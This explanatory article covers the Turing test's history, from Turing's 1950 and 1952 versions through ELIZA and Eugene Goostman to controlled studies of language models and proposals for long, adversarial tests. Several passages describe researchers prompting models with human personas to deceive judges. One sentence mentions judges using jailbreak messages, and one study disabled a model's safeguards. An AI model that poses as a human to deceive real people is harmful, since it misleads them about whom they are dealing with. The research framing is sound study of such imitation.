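# Demanding Turing Tests and the ARC-AGI Benchmarks as Evidence of General Intelligence in AI

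## What is a Turing test?

A Turing test is an experiment in which a person holds a typed conversation with one or more hidden participants and tries to tell whether a human or a machine is answering. It is named after Alan Turing (1912–1954), the British mathematician and wartime codebreaker who proposed it in 1950 as a way to argue about whether machines can think. For decades it was mainly a subject for philosophers and small chatbot competitions. Now that AI systems can hold such conversations, people cite the test, along with scores on puzzle benchmarks such as the ARC-AGI series, when arguing about whether those systems have general intelligence, the ability to do or learn a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones.

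Turing described the test several times between 1950 and 1952, and he changed the players, the judges and the standard of success between versions. Much of the current disagreement over which machines have "passed" comes from those changes.

### The game of 1950

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) begins with a game for three people. A man and a woman sit apart from a questioner, who knows them only as X and Y. The questioner asks them both questions and must then say which is the man. The man tries to cause a wrong answer, while the woman tries to help the questioner. Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth, although insisting that she is the woman doesn't help, since the man can type the same words. A machine then takes the man's part. Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with asking whether the questioner would be wrong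 as often in this version as when the game is played between a man and a woman.

Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game because the question needs definitions of "machine" and "think". If ordinary usage supplied them, an opinion poll could settle whether machines think, which he called absurd. In the game, the interrogator's mistakes can be counted. Jack Copeland, the philosopher who edited a 2004 reprint of Turing's paper, stresses that the game is a criterion for thinking and not a definition of it. Turing conceded that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking and still lose because it thought differently from a person. On Copeland's reading, then, success in the game is arguably enough to show thought, though a machine that fails may still be able to think.

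The players type their answers, ideally over a teleprinter (a typewriter wired to another one in a different room), so that their voices don't identify them. Turing wanted to separate a person's intellectual capacities from the physical ones, and he didn't want to penalize a machine for its appearance. The questioner can still ask about almost any subject. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, which the player declines, a chess problem, and the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The player pauses for about thirty seconds before answering 105,621, but the correct total is 105,721. Turing doesn't mention the error there, but later in the paper he explains that a machine programmed for the game would make deliberate mistakes, because perfect arithmetic would expose it. From the start, the game rewarded resemblance to a person, so a machine could do worse by being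 better than people at a task.

Turing's 1950 paper is less clear about who plays against whom. Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, finds four line-ups in it: a man against a woman, a machine against a woman, a machine against another machine, and a machine against a man. The last is closest to what people now mean by a Turing test. Some commentators have concluded from the second that the machine must impersonate a woman. Copeland thinks this unlikely, and treats the opening game, between the man and the woman, as a baseline for scoring the machine. A man who pretends to be a woman will fool some questioners, and the machine does well if it fools them about as often. This is the only standard of success the paper sets for the game, and it includes no fixed percentage.

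### A forecast that became a pass mark

The percentage most people associate with the test comes from a later passage, where Turing states his own beliefs before answering objections. He expected that in about fifty years, computers would play the game well enough that "an average interrogator" would have at most a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. He expected these computers to have a storage capacity of about 10⁹, which by his definition means a billion binary digits, or roughly 125 megabytes. The Manchester computer of his day had a capacity of 165,000 digits, about six thousand times less.

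Turing was predicting how far engineers would have got by about the year 2000. He opens the sentence with "I believe", and a few lines later he defends publishing conjectures, provided that the author labels them as such. The numbers would also make a strange threshold. A questioner who tossed a coin would be right half the time, so one who is right 70% of the time can still tell the machine from the human, though with many errors.

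Later writers nevertheless turned the guess into a rule. *What Next?*, a 1999 list of research goals for information technology, defines passing as fooling the judge 30% of the time. Gonçalves doubts that Turing meant to specify an experiment at all. He points out that Turing put a second forecast right beside the first, predicting that by the end of the century educated people would speak of thinking machines without expecting to be contradicted. Gonçalves reads the 30% as a round number illustrating that change in opinion. This may understate Turing's interest in the experiment, since his paper recommends waiting until the end of the century and then carrying it out. But the paper omits details an experimenter would need, such as how many questioners to use. Turing also answered the suggestion that someone should try the game at once with existing computers by saying that he was asking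 about imaginable computers, not the ones then available.

### The broadcast of 1952

Turing returned to the test in a radio discussion that the BBC recorded on 10 January 1952, with the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (Turing and Braithwaite, 1952) describes a revised test in which a jury replaces the single questioner. Each jury must judge "quite a number of times", and sometimes the hidden party really is a man. To pass, the machine must fool a "considerable proportion" of the jury, though Turing gave no figure. He also avoided saying that a machine that passed would think, and proposed calling it a "Grade A" machine instead.

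Turing added that the jurors should not be experts on machines. Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, traces this to a remark in Turing's 1948 report that people have little temptation to see intelligence in a thing whose behavior they can explain and predict. Experts would therefore lean against the machine however well it talked. *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) describes the choice of an ordinary judge as a lighthearted challenge to critics who were sure of human superiority, and concedes that it makes the test somewhat easier for the machine. Lay judges are well suited to testing how machines strike the public, but much less suited to finding a machine's weaknesses, because they are the least likely to know where to look.

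Turing set no limits on the questions. Diane Proudfoot, a philosopher at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, examined the surviving scripts in *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, published in IEEE Spectrum. She reports that the judge could ask "anything", and that Turing compared the questions to those in a law court, which are often not really questions. When Newman raised the prospect of a contest with "no questions barred", Turing said it was "at least 100 years" away, which means 2052 or later. The speakers were reading from a script that they had revised beforehand, Turing more than anyone, so his estimate is very unlikely to have been an offhand remark.

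Proudfoot uses the remark to reject the common belief that Turing expected a machine to pass around the year 2000. The two dates are compatible if they refer to different achievements. Turing expected that by 2000 a machine would sometimes mislead an average questioner in five minutes of questioning. The contest he discussed with Newman was harder, and he thought success would take at least another half century. In a demanding Turing test, informed people question the machine without restriction for hours or days and try to expose it. This is closer to the contest he discussed with Newman, though it replaces his lay jurors with experts.

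### Judges, witnesses and win rates

In a Turing test, the judge questions the hidden participants and decides which is human. Many papers call the judge the interrogator, as Turing did. A witness, also Turing's term, is any hidden participant, human or machine. The human witness who competes against the machine is called the foil, a term Copeland introduced in 1993.

In a three-party test, the judge talks to a machine and a human foil and picks the human. In a two-party test, the judge talks to one witness and says whether it is human. Turing described something like both. His 1950 game has three players, but he also mentions a version without the second witness. He likens this version to a viva voce, an oral examination that shows whether a student understands a subject or has learned it "parrot fashion". In his 1952 version, a jury sometimes faces a man and sometimes a machine, and it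 also appears to meet its witnesses one at a time.

Scores from a three-party test are easier to interpret than scores from a two-party test. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) defines the win rate as the share of games in which the judge picks the machine as the human. Exactly one witness in a three-party test is human, so a judge who guesses at random gives the machine a win rate of 50%. A two-party test has no such baseline. Its judge can call every witness human or every witness a machine, so the machine's score depends partly on how trusting the judge is, and it means little unless we know how often the same judges accept real people as human. The three-party judge can also compare the two witnesses' answers directly, instead of comparing one set of answers with a mental picture of how people talk. Turing's forecast for the year 2000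 corresponds to a win rate of at least 30%.

The machines in recent tests are mostly language models, programs that have learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Developers usually train them further on feedback about their answers. During a conversation, the model receives everything both sides have typed so far, plus written instructions called a prompt, and builds its reply one word or fragment of a word at a time. A persona prompt tells the model which human character to play and how to write. Jones and Bergen, for example, told their models to be an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Without any instructions, a model would say that it was an AI system, but their models also did much better with the persona than with a bare request to convince the judge.

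Gonçalves argues that Turing would not have allowed such coaching. In a 1951 lecture, Turing called it "a gross form of cheating" to arrange a machine's education so that the machine grows into a form its makers had planned. Gonçalves infers that a machine built to pass the test does not qualify for it, and he concludes that nobody has ever run a practical Turing test. This inference is hard to reconcile with Turing's other statements. Turing described the machine that makes deliberate errors in arithmetic as "programmed for playing the game", and in 1952 he allowed the computer "all sorts of tricks so as to appear more man-like", which would seem to include a persona prompt.

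### Why short tests reward evasion

If a test allows tricks, the judge needs enough time and freedom to see through them. In most practical tests, judges have had too little of both.

The earliest case is ELIZA, a chatbot published in 1966 by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum. It followed a fixed script, and the best-known version imitated a psychotherapist. The program picked out a keyword in what the user had typed and returned it in a question or a stock remark. Because it seems normal for a therapist to answer a question with another question, the program could play this role without knowing anything. Gonçalves notes that Weizenbaum had asked four years earlier how to make a computer *appear* intelligent, and that Weizenbaum called ELIZA a striking form of Turing's test. Users readily credited the program with understanding, a tendency that became known as the ELIZA effect.

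ELIZA, a rule-following program from the 1960s, still fools a minority of judges. Jones and Bergen included it in their three-party tests to check that judges were paying attention. Over two studies with five-minute games, judges chose it as the human 23% of the time. The rate was 27% among participants recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers. That is within three points of the 30% that some writers treat as the pass mark, which is a good reason to drop that mark. In a later study with fifteen-minute games, Prolific participants chose ELIZA 17% of the time. The extra time may have helped them, but the drop could also be chance, since one group played 73 games and the other 95. Some judges chose ELIZA because it was unhelpful, and one wrote that an AI would not "be so rude". People who expect a chatbot to be polite and informative can mistake a program's failure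 to answer for a person's bad mood.

In the early 1990s, the American businessman Hugh Loebner set up the Loebner Prize, a yearly contest for this kind of performance that ran into the 2010s. According to *Intelligent Conversational Bot for Massive Online Open Courses (MOOCs)* (2016), he offered $100,000 and a gold medal for the first program whose responses nobody could tell from a person's, and a smaller cash prize and a bronze medal each year for the most human-like entry. The yearly award went to the best entry even if all the entries were weak. This encouraged entrants to polish their programs' manner of speaking and gave them little reason to attempt the much harder work of building a program that understood the questions. PC Therapist, a program by Joseph Weintraub, won the first three contests, and Gonçalves sees Weizenbaum's influence in its success. In 1995, Marvin Minsky, one of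 the founders of AI research, urged Loebner to revoke "his stupid prize" and spare the field the annual publicity.

In 2014, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman posed as a thirteen-year-old boy from Ukraine. Judges could therefore attribute its clumsy English, or its ignorance of things any British or American adult would know, to the boy's age and nationality. Press reports announced that a machine had passed the Turing test. Proudfoot, in IEEE Spectrum, denies that it did, although she points out that the 1952 rules let a machine pretend to be a foreigner to dodge awkward questions. The pretence was therefore allowed, and the fault lay in the format, which gave judges too little time to test it. With an afternoon to spare, a judge could have kept asking the boy about his school, his street and his family until it was clear whether his answers were consistent.

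Turing's paper gives a short example of such questioning. In an imaginary oral exam, the examiner asks a witness why the witness's sonnet compares someone to a summer's day and not a spring day. The witness says that "a spring day" wouldn't scan. The examiner replies that "a winter's day" would, and when the witness objects that nobody wants to be compared to one, the examiner brings up Christmas and Mr. Pickwick. Each question builds on the previous answer, so a stock reply or a change of subject would stand out at once. Such questioning also takes time, which is limited in short tests. In the five-minute studies by Jones and Bergen, the median game had eight messages, none longer than 300 characters.

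## How have language models done in controlled Turing tests?

In some controlled tests, judges have picked language models as the human more often than the real person, while in others they have identified the model in nearly every game. In the best-known success, judges picked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, as the human in 73% of five-minute games. In the clearest failure, judges had unlimited time and identified GPT-4-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, in 36 of 37 games. The two research teams drew opposite conclusions about whether a machine has passed the Turing test, but they also tested different models, gave them very different instructions and recruited different judges. Those differences probably explain most of the disagreement.

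### Early tests with a single witness

The first large experiments with language models were two-party tests. In an online game called "Human or Not?", about 1.5 million people held two-minute chats and then guessed whether their partner was a person or a chatbot. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2026) reports that players identified the chatbots 60% of the time. Players knew that their partners were guessing too, and a person could pretend to be a chatbot to mislead their partner. A stilted answer was therefore weaker evidence of a machine than in Turing's game, where the human witness gains nothing by sounding like a machine.

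Jones, Bergen and two colleagues then ran five-minute two-party games. Judges called GPT-4 human in 54% of 100 games. In a second round, with undergraduates as judges, GPT-4o (a later model from the same family) passed for human 77% of the time. The researchers had told the models to act young and a bit sassy, not very knowledgeable, and bad at math. Temtsin and colleagues compare this character to Eugene Goostman, the chatbot that posed as a Ukrainian boy, because both give the judge an excuse for weak answers. The comparison is fair, but the two-party format is a bigger problem. Judges had no human to compare GPT-4 with in the same game, so a score of 54% doesn't show that they found it as convincing as a real person.

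Models of the same generation did badly when judges could compare them with a person. In one small three-party experiment, ChatGPT-4 lost nine of its ten seven-minute games. Ten games are too few for a precise measurement, and Temtsin and colleagues complain that it is unclear whether the judge talked to both witnesses at once. Still, it looked as if language models would fail the test when compared directly with a person.

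### Five minutes against a human foil

Jones and Bergen got a different result in their 2026 study. They ran the same three-party test on 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 volunteers from Prolific. Each person played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the foil, in random order. The judge saw two chat windows side by side and sent the first message in each. After at most five minutes, the judge chose which one was human, rated their confidence in the choice and typed a reason. Participants weren't told whether the choice was right. The software delayed each machine message according to its length, so that instant replies wouldn't give the machine away. The two groups played 1,023 games, with a median length of 4.2 minutes.

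Jones and Bergen first tried seven language models with five prompts and kept the combinations that worked best, which were GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, both with the introverted, slang-using persona. They also ran the two models with a bare prompt that gave them no character to play. Both prompts included facts that the human players would know, such as recent news, the pay for Prolific volunteers and the psychology courses offered at San Diego. ELIZA and GPT-4o with the bare prompt served as weaker opponents for comparison.

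| Machine | Prompt | Win rate, Prolific volunteers | Win rate, undergraduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | persona | 76% (147 games) | 69% (107 games) |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | persona | 65% (139 games) | 45% (108 games) |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | bare | 47% (70 games) | 26% (53 games) |
| GPT-4.5 | bare | 42% (76 games) | 28% (65 games) |
| ELIZA | none | 27% (73 games) | 18% (60 games) |
| GPT-4o | bare | 25% (71 games) | 17% (54 games) |

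Across both groups, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its games with the persona prompt and 36% without it. For LLaMa, the rates were 56% and 38%. With the persona prompt, both groups picked GPT-4.5 over the real human significantly more than half the time. Only the Prolific volunteers did so for LLaMa. Undergraduates picked it in 45% of games, which was too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing. Without the persona prompt, undergraduates picked both models clearly less than half the time.

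ELIZA's low scores show that judges weren't picking at random, since every machine would then have won about half its games. The scores don't show that judges were good at the task, because someone could spot ELIZA and still miss subtler signs of a machine. Whether a score near 50% counts as a pass is a separate statistical question, but it doesn't affect the result for GPT-4.5, which judges identified as the human more often than they did the real person.

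GPT-4.5 won almost three games in four with the persona prompt but did no better than ELIZA without it, at least by the statistical test that Jones and Bergen applied. Press coverage tends to omit the prompt's role. For example, *AI has passed the Turing test* (Rao, 2026) reports in its summary line only that two advanced models passed and convinced people they were human.

Jones and Bergen don't think the prompt undermines their claim. They argue that every program runs on instructions somebody wrote, and that developers could also train the same behavior into a model so that it wouldn't need a prompt. But they concede that current models cannot easily work out for themselves what will seem human. The model kept up the conversation by itself, but people had chosen its character after comparing several, and this choice raised GPT-4.5's score by 37 percentage points.

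Jones and Bergen explain that a machine can seem more human than a person because judges compare each witness with their own idea of how people and chatbots write. The machine wins if it fits a judge's idea of a person better than the human foil does, or if it departs further from what the judge expects of an AI. The foils answered as themselves, and Jones and Bergen suggest that they might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they had also been told to play an introverted 19-year-old. GPT-4.5 therefore didn't write just like a person, despite its win rate of 73%, since judges could tell the two witnesses apart to some extent but usually got wrong which one was human.

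### What the judges asked

Judges rarely asked the kind of questions about knowledge or reasoning that fill Turing's 1950 examples. Jones and Bergen found such questions in only 12% of games. Judges made small talk about the witness's day, job or other personal details in 61% of games, and asked about opinions, feelings, humor or experiences in half. They asked outright whether the witness was human in 19% of games, and in 13% they checked whether it was aware of its situation, such as the weather or the layout of the chat window. Some games fell into several categories.

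Judges were most often right in games where they typed something strange, such as random letters or nonsense words, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to override the model's instructions. They were among the least accurate when they asked about the weather or human experiences. Models are trained on a great deal of writing about these subjects, so they can give plausible answers without any such experience. Few judges tried nonsense or jailbreaks, though, and those who did may have been better judges to begin with. An experimenter would have to assign questions to judges at random to find out whether the questions themselves improve accuracy.

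The judges' reasons show a similar mismatch. They most often mentioned a witness's writing style (27%), such as a typo, or the flow of the conversation (23%), and many wrote that they just had a feeling. Their verdicts were most accurate when they considered how directly a witness dealt with questions or noticed that a witness didn't know something. One judge reasoned that any AI would have known what the witness didn't. Modern language models contain far more knowledge than any one person has, so a convincing model must leave most of it out of its answers, much as Turing expected his machine to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic.

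Undergraduates were better judges than the Prolific volunteers, and they asked more questions about logic and math. But they did better with all but one type of question, so their choice of questions can't be the whole explanation. Jones and Bergen think it may have helped that the students were judging other students, whom they could ask about the latest slang or where to eat on campus. They still chose GPT-4.5 over their fellow students in 69% of games. Knowing how language models work didn't help consistently, and neither did frequent use of chatbots. But this is limited evidence that the models would fool experts, since neither group consisted of people who study such systems for a living.

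### Fifteen minutes instead of five

It is unclear from the five-minute games whether judges needed more time. In longer games, judges were more accurate about LLaMa and less accurate about ELIZA, and there was no clear relationship overall. Judges could end a game early, and one who recognized ELIZA at once had no reason to continue, so the long games against ELIZA probably included more of the judges who were confused by it.

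For that reason, Jones and Bergen ran another study in which every game lasted exactly fifteen minutes. They recruited 205 Prolific volunteers, who played 396 games and exchanged a median of 22 messages with each witness, nearly three times as many as in the shorter games. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so Jones and Bergen gave the same persona prompt to its successor, GPT-5. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of its 150 games and LLaMa in 56% of its 151. GPT-5's margin over 50% was only just statistically significant, and LLaMa's was not. Within these games, the number of messages had no detectable effect on judges' accuracy.

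Jones and Bergen conclude that their earlier result didn't depend on time pressure. Temtsin and colleagues draw attention to the narrower margin, and ask whether a still longer game would reverse the outcome. They acknowledge that the fall from GPT-4.5's score to GPT-5's could be due to the change of model. LLaMa makes a cleaner comparison, because the same model played with the same persona in front of Prolific judges both times. Its win rate went from 65% in the five-minute games to 56% in the fifteen-minute games. (The combined five-minute score for LLaMa was also 56%, but only because it includes the undergraduates, who took no part in the longer study.)

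A nine-point difference between samples of this size would arise by chance about one time in nine. The data are compatible with either no effect of time or an improvement of about 20 points in the judges' accuracy. In the fifteen-minute study, ten extra minutes did not make ordinary judges reliable. It is unclear how much the extra time helped them, and the study provides little basis for guessing what would happen over several hours.

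### GPT-4-Turbo without a time limit

Temtsin and colleagues tried to follow Turing's 1950 paper as closely as possible. The team, mostly based at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, includes Diane Proudfoot, the philosopher who studied the scripts of Turing's 1952 broadcast. They object that earlier experimenters imposed time limits that Turing never set, and compared the machine's results with a fixed percentage instead of with results from the game between a man and a woman. They therefore ran 37 games in which the judge had to tell GPT-4-Turbo from a person, and 37 in which the judge had to tell a man pretending to be a woman from a woman.

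The researchers recruited 185 people from the university, and each person took part only once. Because Turing had asked for judges who weren't experts on machines, they kept students and staff in computer science and philosophy out of the game involving a computer. The judge sat alone in a room with two laptops, one for each witness, while the human witness typed from another room. Everybody first practised on a dummy chatbot, and the judges rehearsed holding two chats at once and recording a decision. Judges had no time limit, and gave their verdict by sticking a note reading "COMPUTER" on one laptop and "HUMAN" on the other.

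The judges were right in 36 of the 37 games against GPT-4-Turbo (97%). In the game between a man and a woman, they were right in only 16 of 37 (43%), which is no better than guessing. (One sentence of the results section swaps these two figures, but the analysis makes clear which is which.) The standard in Turing's paper is that the machine must mislead judges as often as the man does. GPT-4-Turbo fell far short of it, misleading them once while the men did so 21 times.

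The judges took a median of 12 minutes to decide in the computer game and 24 minutes in the other. Only four of the 74 games ended within five minutes. Temtsin and colleagues suggest that the usual five-minute limit may explain why others have reported passes. Their analysis doesn't establish this, since the length of a game did not predict whether the verdict was correct. The analysis could not have shown much about the computer game anyway, because only one verdict in it was wrong.

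The prompt deserves at least as much attention as the time limit. GPT-4-Turbo had to play a student at the University of Canterbury, but could invent the rest of its personality. It had to use formal language, keep answers to two sentences at most and ask few questions, but also make frequent grammatical errors and leave out punctuation. A student who writes formally yet makes frequent mistakes is odd, and one who rarely asks anything back is a poor conversation partner. The model was also supposed to wait before answering, to simulate typing. A language model can't do this by itself, because it only produces the text and other software controls when it is sent. If nothing else slowed down the replies, their speed alone could have exposed the machine.

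Temtsin and colleagues also chose their model in a way that favored the machine less than the San Diego study did. They asked several commercial chatbots whether they were bots and whether they were men or women, and dropped those that admitted to being bots or avoided the second question. They found the GPT-4 family the most suitable and picked GPT-4-Turbo because it was cheaper than GPT-4. This procedure finds a model that stays in character, whereas Jones and Bergen looked for the models and the character that did best with judges.

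Temtsin and colleagues suggest that their result may hold for other language models because progress has become incremental. But they tested only one model with one prompt, which is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion. They have shown that attentive, unhurried students can identify GPT-4-Turbo in this role almost every time, and that claims about language models in general passing the test were too broad.

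### Reading a conversation and conducting one

In both of these experiments, the judge asked the questions. People often have to decide whether a machine wrote what they are reading without being able to ask anything, for example when they follow an argument on social media. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues studied mainly this situation in *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, published in Nature Human Behaviour on 26 October 2026. The more detailed figures here come from the September 2025 preprint. Antipov (2026) reports the same main results in *Человечество провалило тест Тьюринга. Причём машины оказались умнее судей*, a news report on the published version.

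The study had 1,916 human judges and 72,191 trials, but only 11,265 of the trials, less than a sixth, were judgments of conversations. These were two-party judgments, in that the judge classified each speaker separately and could call both human or both machines. In the other trials, the judge typically saw one answer and said whether a person or a machine had produced it. The answer could be a caption for a photograph, a word associated with another word, the main color in a picture, a list of objects or a trace of eye movements.

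Zhang and colleagues had pairs of speakers exchange up to 24 messages about subjects such as films, food or sport. A pair could be two people, two machines or one of each, and the people weren't told which kind of partner they had. Other participants then read whole conversations or just the beginning. They recognized human speakers as human 66% of the time, but recognized machines as machines only 47% of the time. The result is more striking because the models were mostly older ones, including two versions of GPT-3 and Meta's BlenderBot 3.

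Readers judged BlenderBot human 67% of the time when it talked to another copy of itself, slightly more often than they judged real people human in conversations with each other (64%). The figure dropped to 49% when BlenderBot talked to a person. Readers seem to notice a machine more easily when they can compare it with a person, which is also Jones and Bergen's argument for preferring a three-party test.

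The setup left out most of what makes a Turing test difficult. The speakers chatted without trying to expose each other, and readers couldn't follow up on a suspicious answer. The researchers generated a new conversation when two copies of GPT-3 got stuck repeating themselves, and shortened overlong replies from newer models. These steps make sense for a study of whether ordinary machine text can pass for human, but they remove some of the failures a judge would look for.

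Readers did only slightly better with longer extracts, but the more recent models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and LLaMa 3.3) became less convincing in conversations of up to 48 messages. Feedback on practice trials brought no statistically significant improvement. A group of 33 AI experts recognized machine answers more often than other people did, but were no better at recognizing human ones.

Zhang and colleagues also tried live questioning, with a very different result. A judge used a phone app to question a person and GPT-3.5-Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, at the same time. The judges identified both witnesses correctly in all ten conversations, which averaged 2.5 questions each. In three of the ten, the person was pretending to be a machine, so the machine was pretending to be a person in only seven. Seven correct verdicts out of seven are unlikely from pure guessing (a 1 in 128 chance) but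 compatible with judges who are right only 60% of the time. Antipov also warns that there were too few conversations for far-reaching conclusions.

The surviving examples show how judges could identify the machine. One judge, who could see both witnesses' answers side by side, asked them to name a project they had done with AI. The person typed "Object recognition", while the machine wrote a complete, polite sentence saying that it hadn't worked on one but knew how AI could help to analyze neural data. Judges could also identify GPT-3.5-Turbo when it refused to answer a sensitive question and explained that it was an AI program.

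To test whether such refusals were the problem, Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with LLaMa-3-70B, another Meta model, after disabling its safeguards. In 188 trials with 28 participants, the judges were no longer always right. They recognized the machine more often as the conversation went on, up to eight questions and answers. This is the best evidence in the three studies that a longer interrogation helps the judge, although Jones and Bergen found no such effect in their fifteen-minute games. The first few questions may matter more than the later ones, at least if the judge only makes small talk.

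### Software as the judge

Zhang and colleagues also tested software as a judge. They converted each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and wording, and trained a simple statistical classifier to tell human texts from machine texts. The classifier correctly identified 72% of human photo captions and 83% of machine ones, compared with 67% and 46% for people. In conversations, it correctly identified 65% of human sentences and 67% of machine sentences, although it saw only one sentence at a time. People who had read at least several messages scored 66% and 47%.

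The classifier detected BlenderBot more easily than any other model, even though people found it the hardest to detect. Its sentences evidently contained regular patterns that distinguished them from human ones, but people either didn't notice these patterns or didn't know how to interpret them. A machine can therefore convince people that it is human while its writing remains distinguishable from theirs. This is consistent with the GPT-4.5 result, in which judges took the model for the human more often than they did the real people it was compared with.

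The classifier had an advantage, however, because it learned from thousands of labelled examples written by the same models it later had to detect. When Zhang and colleagues tested it on conversations by a model that wasn't in its training data, it did slightly worse than people. When they trained it on only 16 examples, as many as people received in the version with feedback, it did about as well as people. They also asked ChatGPT to judge conversations, and it did poorly with no example and somewhat better than chance with one. Machines can therefore be better judges than people when they are classifiers trained on the models they have to detect, but they may not be when the model is unfamiliar.

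### Why the results conflict

The table below gives the number of correct verdicts in three-party games from the three studies. It leaves out the transcripts, where judges couldn't ask questions.

| Study | Machine | Length of game | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-4.5, persona prompt | up to 5 minutes | 69 of 254 (27%) |
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-4o, bare prompt | up to 5 minutes | 98 of 125 (78%) |
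| Jones and Bergen | GPT-5, persona prompt | 15 minutes | 61 of 150 (41%) |
| Temtsin and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo, student prompt | no limit, median 12 minutes | 36 of 37 (97%) |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo, invented biography | average of 2.5 questions | 7 of 7 (100%) |

Time can't be the main explanation, although Temtsin and colleagues favor it. Most of their Canterbury judges used no more than the 15 minutes that judges had in the longer San Diego games. The Canterbury median was 12 minutes, and about 59% of the judges finished within 14. In the 15-minute San Diego games, judges were right about GPT-5 only 41% of the time. GPT-3.5-Turbo lost all its games after two or three questions. Judges may still benefit from being free to continue until they are sure, instead of having to stop when time runs out.

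The model and its prompt explain much more of the difference. Jones and Bergen also tested GPT-4o, a model close to GPT-4-Turbo, with a bare prompt that lacked a well-chosen character. Judges identified it in 78% of games, and undergraduates did so in 83%, even with only five minutes. On that comparison, the Canterbury and San Diego results are much closer. The earlier two-party games suggest that the GPT-4 family could do better with the right character, so the difference shouldn't be attributed entirely to the model's age. The San Diego character wrote casually and used slang, while the Canterbury character wrote formally and kept its answers short. Judges cited writing style more often than any other reason for their verdicts.

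The judges and their surroundings probably account for part of the rest. At Canterbury, each judge played a single game in a supervised room after a rehearsal. The San Diego judges played up to four games online, and nobody could prevent distractions at home. Zhang and colleagues found that people who read conversations in the laboratory were slightly more accurate than people who read them online. Jones and Bergen found that undergraduates did better than Prolific volunteers against every machine, by between 6 and 21 percentage points. Adding even the largest of these gaps to the 41% accuracy against GPT-5 would raise it only to 62%, so better judges alone are unlikely to produce a result like Canterbury's.

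The choice of foils may also have affected the results, though no study tested this directly. At Canterbury, the judge and the foil belonged to the same university, so the judge could ask about the campus and expect the foil to know the answer. GPT-4-Turbo's prompt included little about the place beyond the names of the university and the city. Jones and Bergen gave their models the current psychology courses. In the live games by Zhang and colleagues, the foils typed on phones, and their short, uneven messages looked very different from GPT-3.5-Turbo's tidy sentences, even though the researchers had set a fifteen-word limit for the model.

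The existing data can't separate the effects of these differences, because the teams changed several things at once. A direct test would have the Canterbury judges question GPT-5 and GPT-4-Turbo, both using the San Diego persona, with no time limit. If the judges still identified both models almost every time, the setting would explain the different results. If GPT-5 won half its games, Temtsin and colleagues' result would mainly reflect the use of an old model with a poor prompt. The second outcome seems more likely on the present evidence.

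All of these results also describe models that developers have since replaced. The newest model in the three studies is GPT-5, from August 2025. Newer models would not necessarily do better, because progress in other skills has not reliably improved imitation. With the bare prompt, GPT-4.5 did no better than the older LLaMa-3.1. In Zhang and colleagues' study, BlenderBot imitated people slightly better than ChatGPT-3.5 did, and some models wrote more accurate photo captions than others but were easier to identify as machines. Developers mostly train their models to be helpful, correct and clear, and a judge can treat all three as signs of a machine.

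## What would a demanding Turing test require?

In the controlled experiments, most games lasted less than half an hour, and the judges were mainly students or paid volunteers. Several people have proposed harder tests, with hours or days of questioning and human participants who do their best to expose the machine. The proposals differ on who should judge, what judges may ask and how far developers may prepare a system. One, by the computer scientist Andrew Ng, tests whether a machine can do a job rather than whether it can imitate a person.

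### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet

The most detailed rules for a long test come from a bet. In 2002, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil bet Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a machine would pass a Turing test by 2029. The Long Now Foundation, a non-profit that promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet. The stake is $20,000, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), and the proceeds go to a charity the winner chooses. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules.

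A committee of three runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each serve on it or appoint someone in their place, and those two members choose a third who holds a middle position. The committee then picks three judges and three human foils. The judges must not know the foils personally or by reputation. Neither the judges nor the foils need to know anything about AI.

In each trial, every judge interviews the computer and all three foils by text chat for two hours each. That takes eight hours per judge and 24 hours for the three judges, and each foil answers questions for six hours. A session includes at least three trials, so it requires at least 72 hours of interviews. In the longer San Diego games, by comparison, judges had 15 minutes to divide between two witnesses.

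After the interviews, each judge labels each of the four candidates human or machine and ranks them from least to most human. The computer passes if it fools at least two of the three judges and its median rank is at least as high as that of two of the foils. The rules don't specify how many trials in a session the computer has to pass.

Both the computer and the foils may make up their life histories. This helps the computer, which has none. It also weakens one of the judge's better methods, checking a biography for inconsistencies, because a person could now give an inconsistent one too. Foils who want the computer to lose would therefore do better to tell the truth.

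Kurzweil rejected the claim that Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test in 2014, and he posted a transcript. He expected a long period of dubious claims before a machine met the standard in his bet.

### A long, informed, adversarial test

Metaculus' forecasting question *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) defines each adjective in its title. A test is long if the machine talks with judges for at least two consecutive hours. It is informed if every judge and every human foil has an expert understanding of current AI systems and the ways they fail. It is adversarial if the judges try in good faith to unmask the machine and the foils try in good faith to show that they are human, which puts judges and foils on the same side.

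Organizers may use any format and medium that let participants communicate in natural language. The machine passes if at least half of the judges rate it more human than at least a fifth of the foils (one, if there are five).

The time requirement is also looser than in the bet. The definition uses the plural "judges", so eight experts with 15 minutes each might satisfy it. Kurzweil's rules give every judge two hours with every candidate.

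Another Metaculus question, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, includes a two-hour adversarial test among its criteria. Participants can send images and audio files as well as text, and the judges must ask interesting and difficult questions.

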